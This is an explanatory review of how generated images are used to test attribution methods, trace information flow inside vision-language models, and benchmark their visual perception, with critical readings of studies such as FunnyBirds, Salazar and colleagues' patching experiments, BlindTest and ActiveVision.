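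In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, BagNet had the highest overall score. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so an explanation map can show its decisions quite directly. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right ones. The approach has since spread to medicine. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a generated dataset for testing whether models make correct predictions for the right reasons.

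### Fixing the importance of each object

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, decide in advance how much each object should count. Their images contain up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, and the label is a number calculated from them. In the simplest version, the formula is

F = 0.55a + 0.27b + 0.18c

where a, b and c are the numbers of the three kinds of object, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a stands for circles and b for squares, an image with two circles and one square has the label 0.55 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.685. The circles contribute 0.55 and the square 0.135.

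Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a network that predicts F accurately must have learned these weights. The argument is reasonable for whole objects, because a network that gave circles the wrong weight would make errors when the number of circles changed. It does not extend to pixels, because a network might recognise a circle from a small piece of its edge. The exact values therefore apply to objects, and spreading them over an object's pixels is a convention.

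To check the values, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a version of LIME that could hide whole objects in every possible combination, at most 2⁶ = 64. They measured the distance between the maps on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (worst). For trained networks, the distance was 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.29 to 0.87 when LIME used the fewest combinations. The reasoning is partly circular, because they took LIME's results getting closer to their values as a sign that LIME was accurate, and then took that closeness as evidence that the values were right. But the values are right by construction for the formula, so the experiment is more useful as a test of LIME.

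With yes-or-no labels, even a completely known rule may not give each object a single correct importance. In one version, again with circles and squares as the relevant shapes, the answer is "yes" if the number of circles minus half the number of squares is at least zero. Each image has at most two of each shape, so the answer is "no" only when there are squares but no circles. A second circle never changes the answer, so the weights 1 and 0.5 do not describe what each object contributes. An image with two circles and no squares gets a "yes", and so does an empty image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found the poorest agreement on images like the two-circle one, where hiding every object left the answer unchanged.

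### Whether the rankings agree

The ranking of explanation methods depends on the network, even on the same images. On FunnyBirds, Input × Gradient (which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient) and RISE (which covers the image with many random masks) ranked in a different order on different networks. Lei and colleagues found that methods which worked on VGG19 failed on other networks.

The same happens on photographs. The table gives Domeniconi and colleagues' average ARCC scores for 1,000 ImageNet photographs; higher scores are better. RefineCAM, their addition to CAM, multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from later layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them.

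| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GradCAM++ with RefineCAM | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ScoreCAM with RefineCAM | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ShapleyCAM with RefineCAM | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| DeepLift | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
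| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

A different method scores best on each network. DeepLift is best on VGG11 but ties for last in the table on Swin-Tiny. RefineCAM raised the score in only 13 of the 20 pairings of network and CAM version, and in only one of the five on Swin-Tiny, although according to the abstract it consistently outperforms existing methods.

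Comparisons between datasets are rougher, because the studies used different networks, scores and versions of the methods. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did well on two datasets. It was among the best of eleven methods in the published version of the CLEVR-XAI study, according to BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*, but the source there is a co-author who had helped develop LRP. On FunnyBirds, a version of LRP for transformers had the second-highest score. The CLEVR-XAI scores may be too high for every method, because Arras and colleagues tuned the settings on the benchmark itself and reported the best variant of each.

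Results for LIME conflict. It failed on the cellular automata but came close to the known values when it could hide whole objects. On FunnyBirds, it found the important parts about as well as Integrated Gradients but ranked them poorly. Much of this difference could come from which regions LIME hides. Integrated Gradients was the best general-purpose method on average on FunnyBirds, but the table shows that several versions of CAM beat it on photographs.

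None of these studies reports a ranking of the same methods, using the same networks, on both generated images and photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues came closest. They ran ten methods with four network designs on both, but used the results on the generated images to rank metrics rather than methods. Their ranking on photographs also depends on ARCC, which they chose because it did well on generated images. Zhang and colleagues' marked photographs can't show whether the two rankings would agree, because a match with human judgement doesn't prove that the model used the same region.

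Hesse and colleagues believe their findings carry over well to real data, but recommend testing on natural images too. Their best evidence concerns ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by pairing patches of the image with similar patches from the training set. On FunnyBirds, only 510 of 1,000 patches touched the same part of the bird as the training patch they were paired with, and 26.3% touched no part at all. An earlier study had also found that people often did not see ProtoPNet's paired patches as similar.

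## Tracing how a model computes its answer

An attribution map scores regions of the image but doesn't show how the model gets from the pixels to the answer. Interpretability researchers study this by recording or altering the model's internal activity, and many generate their own images for the purpose. The two images in a counterfactual pair differ in only one factor, so any difference in the model's activity must come from that factor. By contrast, two photographs of a dog on different sides of a chair probably also differ in the dog, the chair, the room and the light.

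Accuracy on the sameness tests could not show whether a transformer compares objects or measures their overall resemblance. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) is an early study of what happens inside vision transformers. According to its subtitle, they represent relations between objects. More recent studies mostly examine VLMs, which have to combine an image with a question.

### Reading, copying and separating activity

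In a VLM, each patch of the image becomes a list of numbers called an image token, and the words of the question become text tokens. All the tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts its answer from the last token.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a layer's recorded activity while leaving the model unchanged. If a probe can tell "left" from "right" on new images, the activity contains information about position, but the model may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

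Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another to test whether that activity affects the answer. Suppose image A shows a circle on the left, image B shows the same circle on the right, and the question is "Where is the circle?"

1. Run the model on both images and store the activity.
2. Run it on A again, but at layer 10 replace the image tokens with those from B. Leave the text tokens alone.
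3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.

If the answer changes to "right", the later layers took the position from the image tokens. If it stays "left", the information had probably already moved, perhaps to the text tokens, and patching those should change the answer. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information is at each stage.

The effect can also be partial. If P is the probability of the answer "right", the restoration score is

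R = (P(patched) − P(A)) / (P(B) − P(A))

If P is 0.02 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.49 after patching, R is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5, so the patch produced half the possible change.

A sparse autoencoder separates activity into parts. In most layers, a single number contributes to representing many things at once. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

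h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + … + b

For any one input, nearly all z values are zero. Ideally, one direction stands for "red" and another for "circle", and a researcher can strengthen or delete either. Training does not guarantee that the directions match human concepts, so researchers need images with known contents to check them.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Visual information can reach the last token directly from the image tokens or indirectly through the text tokens. Earlier studies disagreed about which route VLMs use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the route depends on the task.

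Each of the three generated datasets has 400 images of coloured shapes on a white background divided into a 3-by-3 grid. The images use six shapes and six colours. In the recognition set, one shape lies above, below, left or right of the centre, and the model has to name it. The location set has the same layout, but the model has to say where the shape is. The relation set adds a second shape in the centre, and the model has to say where the outer shape is relative to it.

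The two images in each counterfactual pair come with the same question and differ only in what it asks about. In a recognition pair, the shape is different but its colour and position are the same. In a location pair, the shape moves, and in a relation pair, the outer shape moves while the central one stays in place. Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight VLM with 4 billion parameters, answered every question in the three sets correctly, but only about a quarter of them when it received no useful image.

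Salazar and colleagues patched the image tokens, the text tokens and the last token separately at each layer. On recognition, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens changed the answer throughout most of the network. The last token therefore took the shape's identity directly from the image tokens. On relations, patching the image tokens changed the answer only in the earlier layers. In the middle layers the information moved to the text tokens, and after that only patching the text tokens or the last token changed the answer.

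They also patched the text tokens at all layers at once, so the text tokens carried information from one image and the image tokens from the other. The answer followed the text tokens in 98% of relation pairs but in none of the recognition or location pairs.

The contrast between location and relation is surprising because both kinds of pair involve the same change. The second shape is always in the centre, so "above the square" and "at the top of the image" always coincide. The model could answer the relation questions from the outer shape's position alone, yet it used a different route. The route must therefore depend on the question or on the presence of a second shape. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may do most of its combining and comparing in the text tokens, but these drawn scenes don't require it to compare two positions.

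The wording of the question can also change the route. When the prompt for the recognition task listed the possible answers, some of the information about the shape went through the text tokens, although accuracy stayed at 100%. Paraphrasing the prompt without changing the task or the answer format did not change the route.

### Available information and used information

Many earlier studies relied on attention knockout, which blocks one group of tokens from attending to another and measures the loss of accuracy. Blocking the direct route in Qwen3-VL-4B left its accuracy on all three drawn sets at 100%, even though patching shows that the model uses this route for recognition and location. The model evidently had another route available. Knockout tests whether a model needs a route, so on its own it can miss one that the model uses but can do without.

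To confirm this, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the text tokens from a run with the real image. It then chose the correct answer in every case on all three drawn sets. The text tokens must therefore contain the shape's identity even though the model normally takes it from the image tokens. For location, this result depends on how they scored the answers. The model's most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, but the correct direction always ranked highest among the four permitted answers. (With the real images, "center" was also the most probable word in 184 cases, so the perfect accuracy on this set depends on the same restriction.)

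The patching and knockout results are harder to reconcile in LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM. Salazar and colleagues report that patching also showed the direct route for recognition in this model. But when they blocked the text tokens from getting information from the image, accuracy in naming drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. If the last token got the shape directly from the image tokens, it should still have been able to do so with the text tokens blocked. Either the patching missed part of the process or the blocking disrupted the text tokens in some other way.

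A probe's results can also differ from a model's answers. For a class project at ETH Zurich, *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) generated 5,424 images with two to five shapes in eight colours and three sizes. In half of the images, arrows connect some of the shapes. They questioned Qwen3-VL-4B about the images and trained a probe on the attention maps of each of its 36 layers, which record how much weight the model gives to each part of the image.

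The model chose the correct answer only 51.2% of the time when asked which objects were connected, even though the probes could decode the connections from its attention maps fairly well at every layer. It was right 92.1% of the time when asked which way an arrow pointed, but the probes did little better than chance on that task. The probes may have missed the arrow's direction because Geetha and colleagues averaged the maps over 32 attention heads, the separate attention units within a layer. Averaging could easily erase a signal carried by only a few heads. Attention maps also show where information comes from, but not what it is.

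Half of the images are copies in which the program has redrawn the scene without one object or relation. On these copies, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 74.1% for counting and from 92.1% to 76.4% for arrow direction. It hardly changed for colours, and it rose slightly for the relative position of two objects, from 61.8% to 64.5%. Geetha and colleagues generated the questions from the recorded contents of each image, so the correct answers should match the redrawn scene, and a model that uses the image would also have stable accuracy. The stable results therefore don't justify their inference that the model answers colour and position questions without using the image. Counterfactual pairs with a fixed question, like those of Salazar and colleagues, would be a better test.

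### Strengthening features

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features behind different kinds of visual reasoning. Its dataset generator places shapes of 15 kinds and 12 colours on a 4-by-4 grid and writes seven types of question, such as counting, comparing and completing a pattern. It produced 9,000 examples at three levels of difficulty. A separate program recalculated every answer from the recorded scene and found no errors.

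A probe on layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger version of the same VLM, identified the type of question with 99.37% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Zhou takes this layer as the place where visual reasoning emerges. But the probe used an average over all tokens, including those of the question, whose wording gives away its type. "How many" signals counting, for example, and "Are there more" signals comparison. In the part of the model that processes only the image, the probe's accuracy was about 34%. The high accuracy at layer 21 may therefore show little more than that the model has processed the question.

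Zhou then trained the autoencoder on this layer. Its dictionary has 32,768 directions, of which at most 32 are active at a time. One set of features consisted of those that were much more active for one type of question than for the others, and another of those that distinguished reasoning from plain description. To change the features in a set S, Zhou multiplied their activity by a factor λ, but only in the image tokens:

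h′ = h + Σⱼ (λ − 1) zⱼfⱼ, for every feature j in S

Setting λ to 2 doubles the strength of the features, and setting it to 0 removes them. Doubling the strength of the first set raised accuracy on test questions by 0.37 percentage points, or about two questions in 600. Changing both sets together lowered accuracy by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that the features interfere with one another and can't be combined as independent parts.

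The evidence for interference is weak. For the combined sets, Zhou used λ = 0.5 to keep the overall size of the change the same, but according to the formula this halves the features instead of strengthening them. The experiment would then compare strengthening one set with weakening two. Under the formula, λ = 1 should change nothing, but Zhou reports a loss of 16 points at that setting in layer 10, so the program may not have followed the formula. It may have replaced the activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. A control with shuffled sets of features also changed 14.73% of the answers, the same share as the real combination on the same questions, although it lowered accuracy by 0.67 points instead of 1.67.

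Deleting the first set had a much larger effect, changing 57% of the answers, so these features, or others closely tied to them, matter to the model's output. The result doesn't show that they carry out reasoning, because deleting a feature that represents colour would also change many answers.

### Adding a relation as a vector

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, looked for a model's representation of a relation such as "above". They arranged cut-out pictures of objects so that each image has a reference object near the centre, four others above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth farther away. The model sees four example images, each with the names of two objects, and the relation between the two is the same in all four. It then gets a new image and the name of the reference object, and has to name the object that has the same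 relation to it.

To find the relation inside the model, they used a form of patching on the last token:

1. For each attention head, average its activity over many prompts whose examples all show "above".
2. Run the model on a prompt whose four examples each show a different relation, so that they give no useful information.
3. Replace one head's activity with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct object rises.
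4. Add up the averages for the ten heads with the largest effect. The sum is called a function vector.

They then gave the model a question with no examples and added the function vector to the last token's activity at one layer. If the vector represents "above", the model should name the object above the reference object.

Qwen3-VL-4B learned little from the examples. Its accuracy was 19.5% without examples and 26.8% with four. A question without examples doesn't specify a relation, and guessing among the five other objects would give 20%. On images of ten objects that Fu and colleagues had kept out of the earlier steps, the function vector gave 23.3% accuracy, compared with 21.3% for four examples. They then trained the vector on 1,000 images without changing the model, which raised accuracy to 72.2%.

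The trained vector shows that the model can find an object by its relation to another when a single added vector specifies that relation. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally handles relations, because the model's attention heads may never produce such a vector. The untrained vector is closer to the model's normal activity, but it helped only slightly.

Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors. For diagonal relations such as "above left", they used a weighted sum of the four basic vectors. They set the weights from one example, giving more weight to a vector if it made the example's correct answer more probable. This reached 45.1% accuracy with Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 28.7% for four ordinary examples. With OpenFlamingo, an older model, the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%.

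### What the image encoder preserves

A VLM's language model can use only the information that its image network, or encoder, has preserved. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tests whether 26 pretrained encoders preserve which shape is in which position. Suppose the reference image shows a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The correct match also has a circle on the left and a square on the right, but in two other colours. Two of the three wrong choices swap the shapes, and the third shows the circle twice. The encoder's choice is the image whose representation has the highest cosine similarity to the reference image's, so the test involves no training.

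Guessing would give 25%. The best encoders were Barlow Twins (44.6%) and VICReg (43.6%), whose training discourages different numbers in the representation from carrying the same information. The three CLIP encoders scored between 12.6% and 13.8%. These scores are below chance, since guessing on 500 trials would rarely score more than four points away from 25%, though Chung and Kim call them near chance. Eighteen of the 26 encoders scored below 20%, so they chose wrong images more often than guessing would. Colour may be the reason, because the published procedure rules out shared colours only between the reference image and the correct one, so a wrong image may sometimes have matched the reference image's colours.

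Even the best scores are only modest evidence that an encoder preserves the arrangement. An encoder that encoded which shapes were present, but not where, could score 33% by ruling out the image with two circles and guessing among the other three. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg clearly exceeded this. In a simpler control, encoders had to tell whether two images had the same arrangement. Half of the "different" pairs had shapes swapped, and the other half had a new shape. Five encoders, including Barlow Twins and VICReg, scored exactly 75%, as they would if they detected every new shape and no swaps.

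Chung and Kim also looked for a property that predicts these scores. They measured how strongly each encoder's output responds to small changes of the input in different directions. If σᵢ is the strength of the response in direction i, the effective number of directions is

(Σᵢ σᵢ)² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

This number is 4 when four responses are equally strong and 1 when only one of the four is nonzero. Across the 26 encoders, it correlated at 0.69 with the matching scores. Common measures of how evenly an encoder spreads out its representations of different images had correlations of about 0.1 or less. The three encoders with the highest matching scores are the only ResNet-50s in the study, so their architecture may explain part of the pattern.

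A representation may encode the arrangement even if its cosine similarity scores are low. ResNet-50 did poorly on ShapeY's similarity test, although a linear classifier could identify most of the objects. Chung and Kim avoided trained probes. A VLM also usually receives a separate token for each image patch, which can preserve positions that a summary of the whole image loses.

### Repeating the analysis on photographs

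A mechanism found with drawn shapes may not be the one a model uses on photographs. Four of the five recent studies include some test on natural images, but they differ in what they repeat. Geetha and colleagues used only drawn scenes, so it is unknown whether their probes would give the same results on photographs.

Fu and colleagues repeated their method on GQA, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations. They used seven spatial relations and five actions, such as "holding" and "riding". Adding the trained vectors more than doubled the accuracy the models reached without examples, and it improved accuracy more than giving the models four examples did. But Fu and colleagues derived new vectors from the photographs and added them at layer 8 instead of layer 19, so the vectors found in drawn scenes may not work on photographs.

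Zhou applied the features from the drawn scenes to other datasets without adjustment, which is a stricter test. On three datasets of photographs, doubling the first set of features changed accuracy by +2.54, +1.37 and −0.33 percentage points, while changing both sets of features lowered it by 6.29, 4.53 and 3.18 points. The effects were mostly in the same direction as on the drawn scenes. Zhou notes that this shows the intervention has similar effects on other datasets, but doesn't show that the features have the same meaning there. The doubts about the formula also apply to these results.

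Chung and Kim checked whether their measure of sensitivity predicts success on SugarCrepe, a related task in which a model has to choose between a correct caption for a photograph and a slightly altered one. Across 13 versions of CLIP, the correlation between sensitivity and success was again 0.69, though accuracy on ImageNet predicted success almost as well (0.67). When they adjusted for architecture and the other predictor, only the correlation with sensitivity remained statistically significant. They did not repeat their matching test on photographs.

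Salazar and colleagues made the closest comparison, patching the same model in the same way on both kinds of image. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the text tokens when they conflicted with the image tokens.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Natural-image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Relation | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Location | 0.0 | 89.9 |

The routes for recognition and relations stayed the same, but the route for location reversed. InternVL3.5, another VLM, showed the same reversal, as did the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-1.5 used the text route for location on both kinds of image.

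The photograph pairs are less well controlled than the drawn pairs. For relations and location, Salazar and colleagues mirrored each photograph, which swaps left and right but also moves everything else in the scene. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects, and only 61 pairs were usable. One of the five sources of relation images consists of rendered CLEVR-style scenes, but the result was the same for all five.

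Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model computes location by a different route in photographs than in drawn scenes because a photograph usually contains several objects, and the model must first find the one in the question. Their drawn location scenes contain only one shape, so they don't require this step. Researchers could test this explanation by using a generator to add other shapes to these scenes one at a time, repeating the patching after each addition to see whether the route changes and, if so, at how many shapes.

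## Testing perception in vision-language models

Most evaluations of VLMs score only the answers. Popular benchmarks pair questions with photographs, charts or diagrams, but a model can answer some of the questions without the picture. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study for the claim that 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a common set of college-level problems with pictures, don't need the picture. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) cites the same study for a weaker claim, that VLMs can score over 40% on MMMU without processing the image. The weaker claim is safer, because a model also gets some questions right by guessing. If every question had four options, a model that worked out a share k of the answers from the text and guessed the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 42.9% would then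 mean that k is only about 24%.

A benchmark's images and answers may also have leaked into the training data, since developers train VLMs on huge collections of material. Azad, Jain and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for generating new test images in *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models*. Even without leakage, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. A model that fails a chemistry question about a diagram may have misread the diagram, lacked the chemistry knowledge, or reasoned badly. With a generator, testers can draw new images and ask something as simple as how many circles there are.

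### Line crossings and overlapping circles

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that require almost no knowledge or reasoning. In one, the model counts how many times two coloured lines, each with a single bend, cross; the answer is zero, one or two. In another, it says whether two filled circles overlap or touch. The table shows accuracy (%) for four leading VLMs of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gives separate results for circles and pentagons in the task of counting overlapping shapes.

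| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
| Count rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
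| Count coloured paths between two stations | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 77.8%, and scored highest on every task except the one with two circles, where Gemini 1.5 Pro did best. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect people to score 100%.

The two-circle results look better than they are when compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The generator uses 16 distances between the circles, from a clear overlap to a wide gap, and the circles are apart at ten of them. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be right 62.5% of the time, or 69% if tangent circles count as not overlapping. GPT-4o's accuracy of 75.9% is not far above these figures.

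The errors in counting circles suggest that the models relied partly on their familiarity with the Olympic logo. Each image shows five to nine circles in two rows, as in the logo. All four models counted five circles with at least 83% accuracy, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted an image with more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. Its overall accuracy on circles was 20.25%, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "5".

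An early version of the paper compared the models' vision at best to that of a short-sighted person and at worst to that of an intelligent blind person making educated guesses. Willison (2024), who blogs about software and AI, disliked the comparison. The current abstract drops it and attributes the models' errors to the language models' failure to turn visual information into correct answers.

### Later scores on the same tasks

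Newer models have improved on these tasks, but not steadily. In later tests by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, longer reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model averaged 72.75%, and a version that reasons at length before answering averaged 71.59%.

*Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) reuses four of the tasks. Wizwand's table of collected results, *Visual Reasoning on Blind (test)* (2026), lists March 2026 scores on the same four tasks. An unnamed model with a plain prompt averaged 65.6% and scored 73% on line crossings. A method called SEVEX raised these figures to 72.4% and 90.5%, but hardly improved counting of overlapping shapes (50.4% to 52.4%). Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* (2026) lists small models, including Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters at 61.9% and GPT-5 Nano at 40.2%. These figures are second-hand, and neither table includes the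 largest models of 2026, so whether those models can solve the original tasks remains open.

### Raising one difficulty at a time

An optician's chart has smaller letters on each line, so the result is the line at which the reader starts to fail. *BYO-Eval* applies this idea to VLMs. Arnould and colleagues generate images in which one difficulty increases, such as the number of objects, while the camera, the lighting and other settings stay the same. Their scenes show chess pieces on a board or playing cards on a poker table, and their software works as follows:

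1. The user writes a configuration file that gives each setting either a fixed value or a range.
2. The program lists every combination of the values in those ranges and plans several images for each. For example, one to four objects, five levels of blur and ten images per combination make 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 images.
3. Blender builds and renders each scene, and the program records what it contains.
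4. The program sends each image to a VLM with a question, compares the reply with the record and calculates the accuracy and the size of the errors at each level.

In the main experiment, Arnould and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to count between 1 and 21 chess pieces, with ten images for each number. They told it in the prompt that this was not a real game and that the pieces could be anywhere. All 210 answers cost $0.44 and took about 12 minutes. GPT-4.1 was always right with up to five pieces. With 6 to 15 pieces it was off by about one on average, and its errors grew beyond 15. It tended to overcount chess pieces slightly, but with 10 to 15 cards it undercounted by more than one card on average.

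An average over all levels would hide such a pattern. The models and all the figures (accuracy in %) in the following example are invented.

| Number of objects | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 60 |
| 3–4 | 100 | 60 |
| 5–6 | 100 | 60 |
| 7–8 | 0 | 60 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Someone who never needs to count more than six objects could rely on A, but B would still be wrong four times in ten. The two models probably fail for different reasons. A fails when there are too many objects, but B's errors don't depend on the number, so they may come from something else, such as misreading the question. If no test image had more than six objects, A's average would rise to 100% and B's would stay the same.

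Arnould and colleagues compared eight models on counting chess pieces, using 40 images for each number of pieces and a different prompt from the main experiment. The table shows the models' accuracy (%).

| Model | 1–4 pieces | 5–9 pieces | 10–21 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 75 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87 | 58 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 64 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75 | 61 | 27 |
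| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75 | 57 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 65 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 63 | 34 | 17 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50 | 12 | 7 |

GPT-4.1 made some errors here even with one to four pieces. Its perfect accuracy on those counts in the main experiment may have come from the different prompt used there or from luck. A model with a true accuracy of 94% would have about an 8% chance (0.94⁴⁰) of getting 40 images in a row right.

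On a board of fixed size, adding pieces also leaves less space between them. The curve therefore reflects both the number of pieces and how crowded they are, and the BlindTest results show that crowding matters by itself. A generator could separate the two effects by enlarging the board as the number of pieces grows.

Other tasks in *BYO-Eval* involve locating and identifying objects. On a 4-by-4 board, Llama 4 Scout located a single piece correctly only 29% of the time, often naming rows and columns that don't exist. It probably assumed a standard 8-by-8 board, just as other models assumed an Olympic logo. In the paper's table, GPT-4.1 located objects with 83% accuracy and GPT-4.1-mini with 98%, although Arnould and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 was slightly more robust at this task.

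They also recreated 80 of the chess scenes with real pieces, using one to eight pieces per scene. For most models, the average counts on the photographs and on the rendered images had a correlation above 0.99. This does not establish that the counts matched, because a model that counted perfectly on rendered images but reported only two thirds of the pieces in every photograph would have a correlation of 1.

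### More tasks and three dimensions

*The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) covers more skills than *BYO-Eval*, which covers a few in detail. It has 30 tasks, each with its own program that draws simple coloured shapes. The tasks include finding which object has vanished, matching a shape to its shadow and solving a maze. Each task has 200 images, ten at each of 20 sizes, where the size may be the number of objects or steps.

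Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, scored highest with 66.9%, followed by GPT-5-mini (55.2%), o4-mini (52.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (50.8%). GPT-4o scored 31.7%. Sixteen students answered a random selection of the questions and scored more than 26 percentage points higher than the best model on the same selection. The gap was largest on the task of listing the colours present, where the students scored 90% and the best model scored 6.67%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models confuse similar colours, such as turquoise and blue, even though the prompt includes colour samples.

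Every model became less accurate as the images grew more complex. The scoring rule accounts for part of this decline. In 13 of the tasks, the answer is a list or set that may get longer as size increases, and one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each item right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 86% of five-item lists entirely right (0.97⁵) but only 54% of 20-item lists (0.97²⁰), although its perception was equally good in both. The scoring rule can't explain the gap between the models and the students, because the students answered questions of all sizes under the same rule.

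Azad and colleagues tested models' perception of depth and height with GeoMeter, a set of about 4,000 images and 11,200 image-question pairs. Some images show flat shapes that partly cover one another, and the model has to identify which is on top. Others are CLEVR-style Blender scenes, where the model has to identify which object is closer to the camera. The height tasks require it to rank three or five towers by height. Some towers stand on a platform, so the tower that reaches highest in the picture is not always the tallest.

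Of the 18 models, GPT-4o scored highest on average, with 34.7% on multiple-choice questions and 54.6% on true-or-false questions. Three people who answered a sample scored 90.8% and 98.0%, respectively. Even the best true-or-false score was close to chance. The models did much better on a simpler test of basic shapes and sizes, so a general inability to answer questions about drawings is unlikely to explain their low scores. All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Eureka* (2024), a broader evaluation of AI models, reuses about 1,086 of the pairs.

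### Frontier models and tools in 2026

More recent models still do badly on some simple-looking tasks. In *BabyVision*, a benchmark of basic visual abilities, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7 and adults averaged 94.1. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, Gemini scored 83.3% on tracing lines through intersections, while most of the other models scored zero.

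The gap is wider in ActiveVision, a benchmark that Zhang, Tao and colleagues presented in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). Its 17 tasks require an observer to keep looking back at the image, for example to follow a rope through a tangle or count the separate regions on a map. A program first draws each scene with exact positions and shapes. GPT-image-2, an image-generating model, then makes the drawing look more like a photograph, for example by turning a tangle of loops into ropes on driftwood. This second step could change the correct answer, but three people agreed with the recorded answers 96.1% of the time, so it rarely did.

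GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models, with 9 of 85 items correct (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got 3 right (3.5%). With so few items, the 95% margin of error for GPT-5.5's score is about 6.5 percentage points, which makes the order of the models uncertain but is too small to explain the gap between models and people. GPT-5.5 got 2 items right when it received the questions without the images, and also got 2 right when it had the images but its extra reasoning was switched off.

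Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased accuracy by 8 points and cost nearly a hundredfold. On two tasks that involve comparing panels, more reasoning made it miss more differences. At the lowest setting, it missed 73% of the real differences and wrongly reported 21% of the identical parts as different. At the three highest settings, it reported no differences.

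Zhang and colleagues also let models write and run image-processing code, which can crop, measure or compare parts of an image. Claude Fable 5 then solved 50.6% of the items, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The code helped most with matching and comparing shapes. All three models still failed every item that asked them to count tangled loops.

In one failure, the model had to count the enclosed regions in a network of lines. In a connected network without crossings, this number is the number of lines minus the number of junctions, plus 1. The image had 77 lines and 68 junctions, so the correct answer was 10. The model's code confused parts of the network with the cobblestones behind it and found only 67 lines and 56 junctions, which gave a plausible but wrong answer of 12. Zhang and colleagues argue that a glance at the marked-up image would expose errors like this in some of their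 examples, but the models can't see well enough to notice them. The textures also put the code at a disadvantage, because standard image-processing methods work best on clean drawings. Testing the same models on the original drawings would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the textures.

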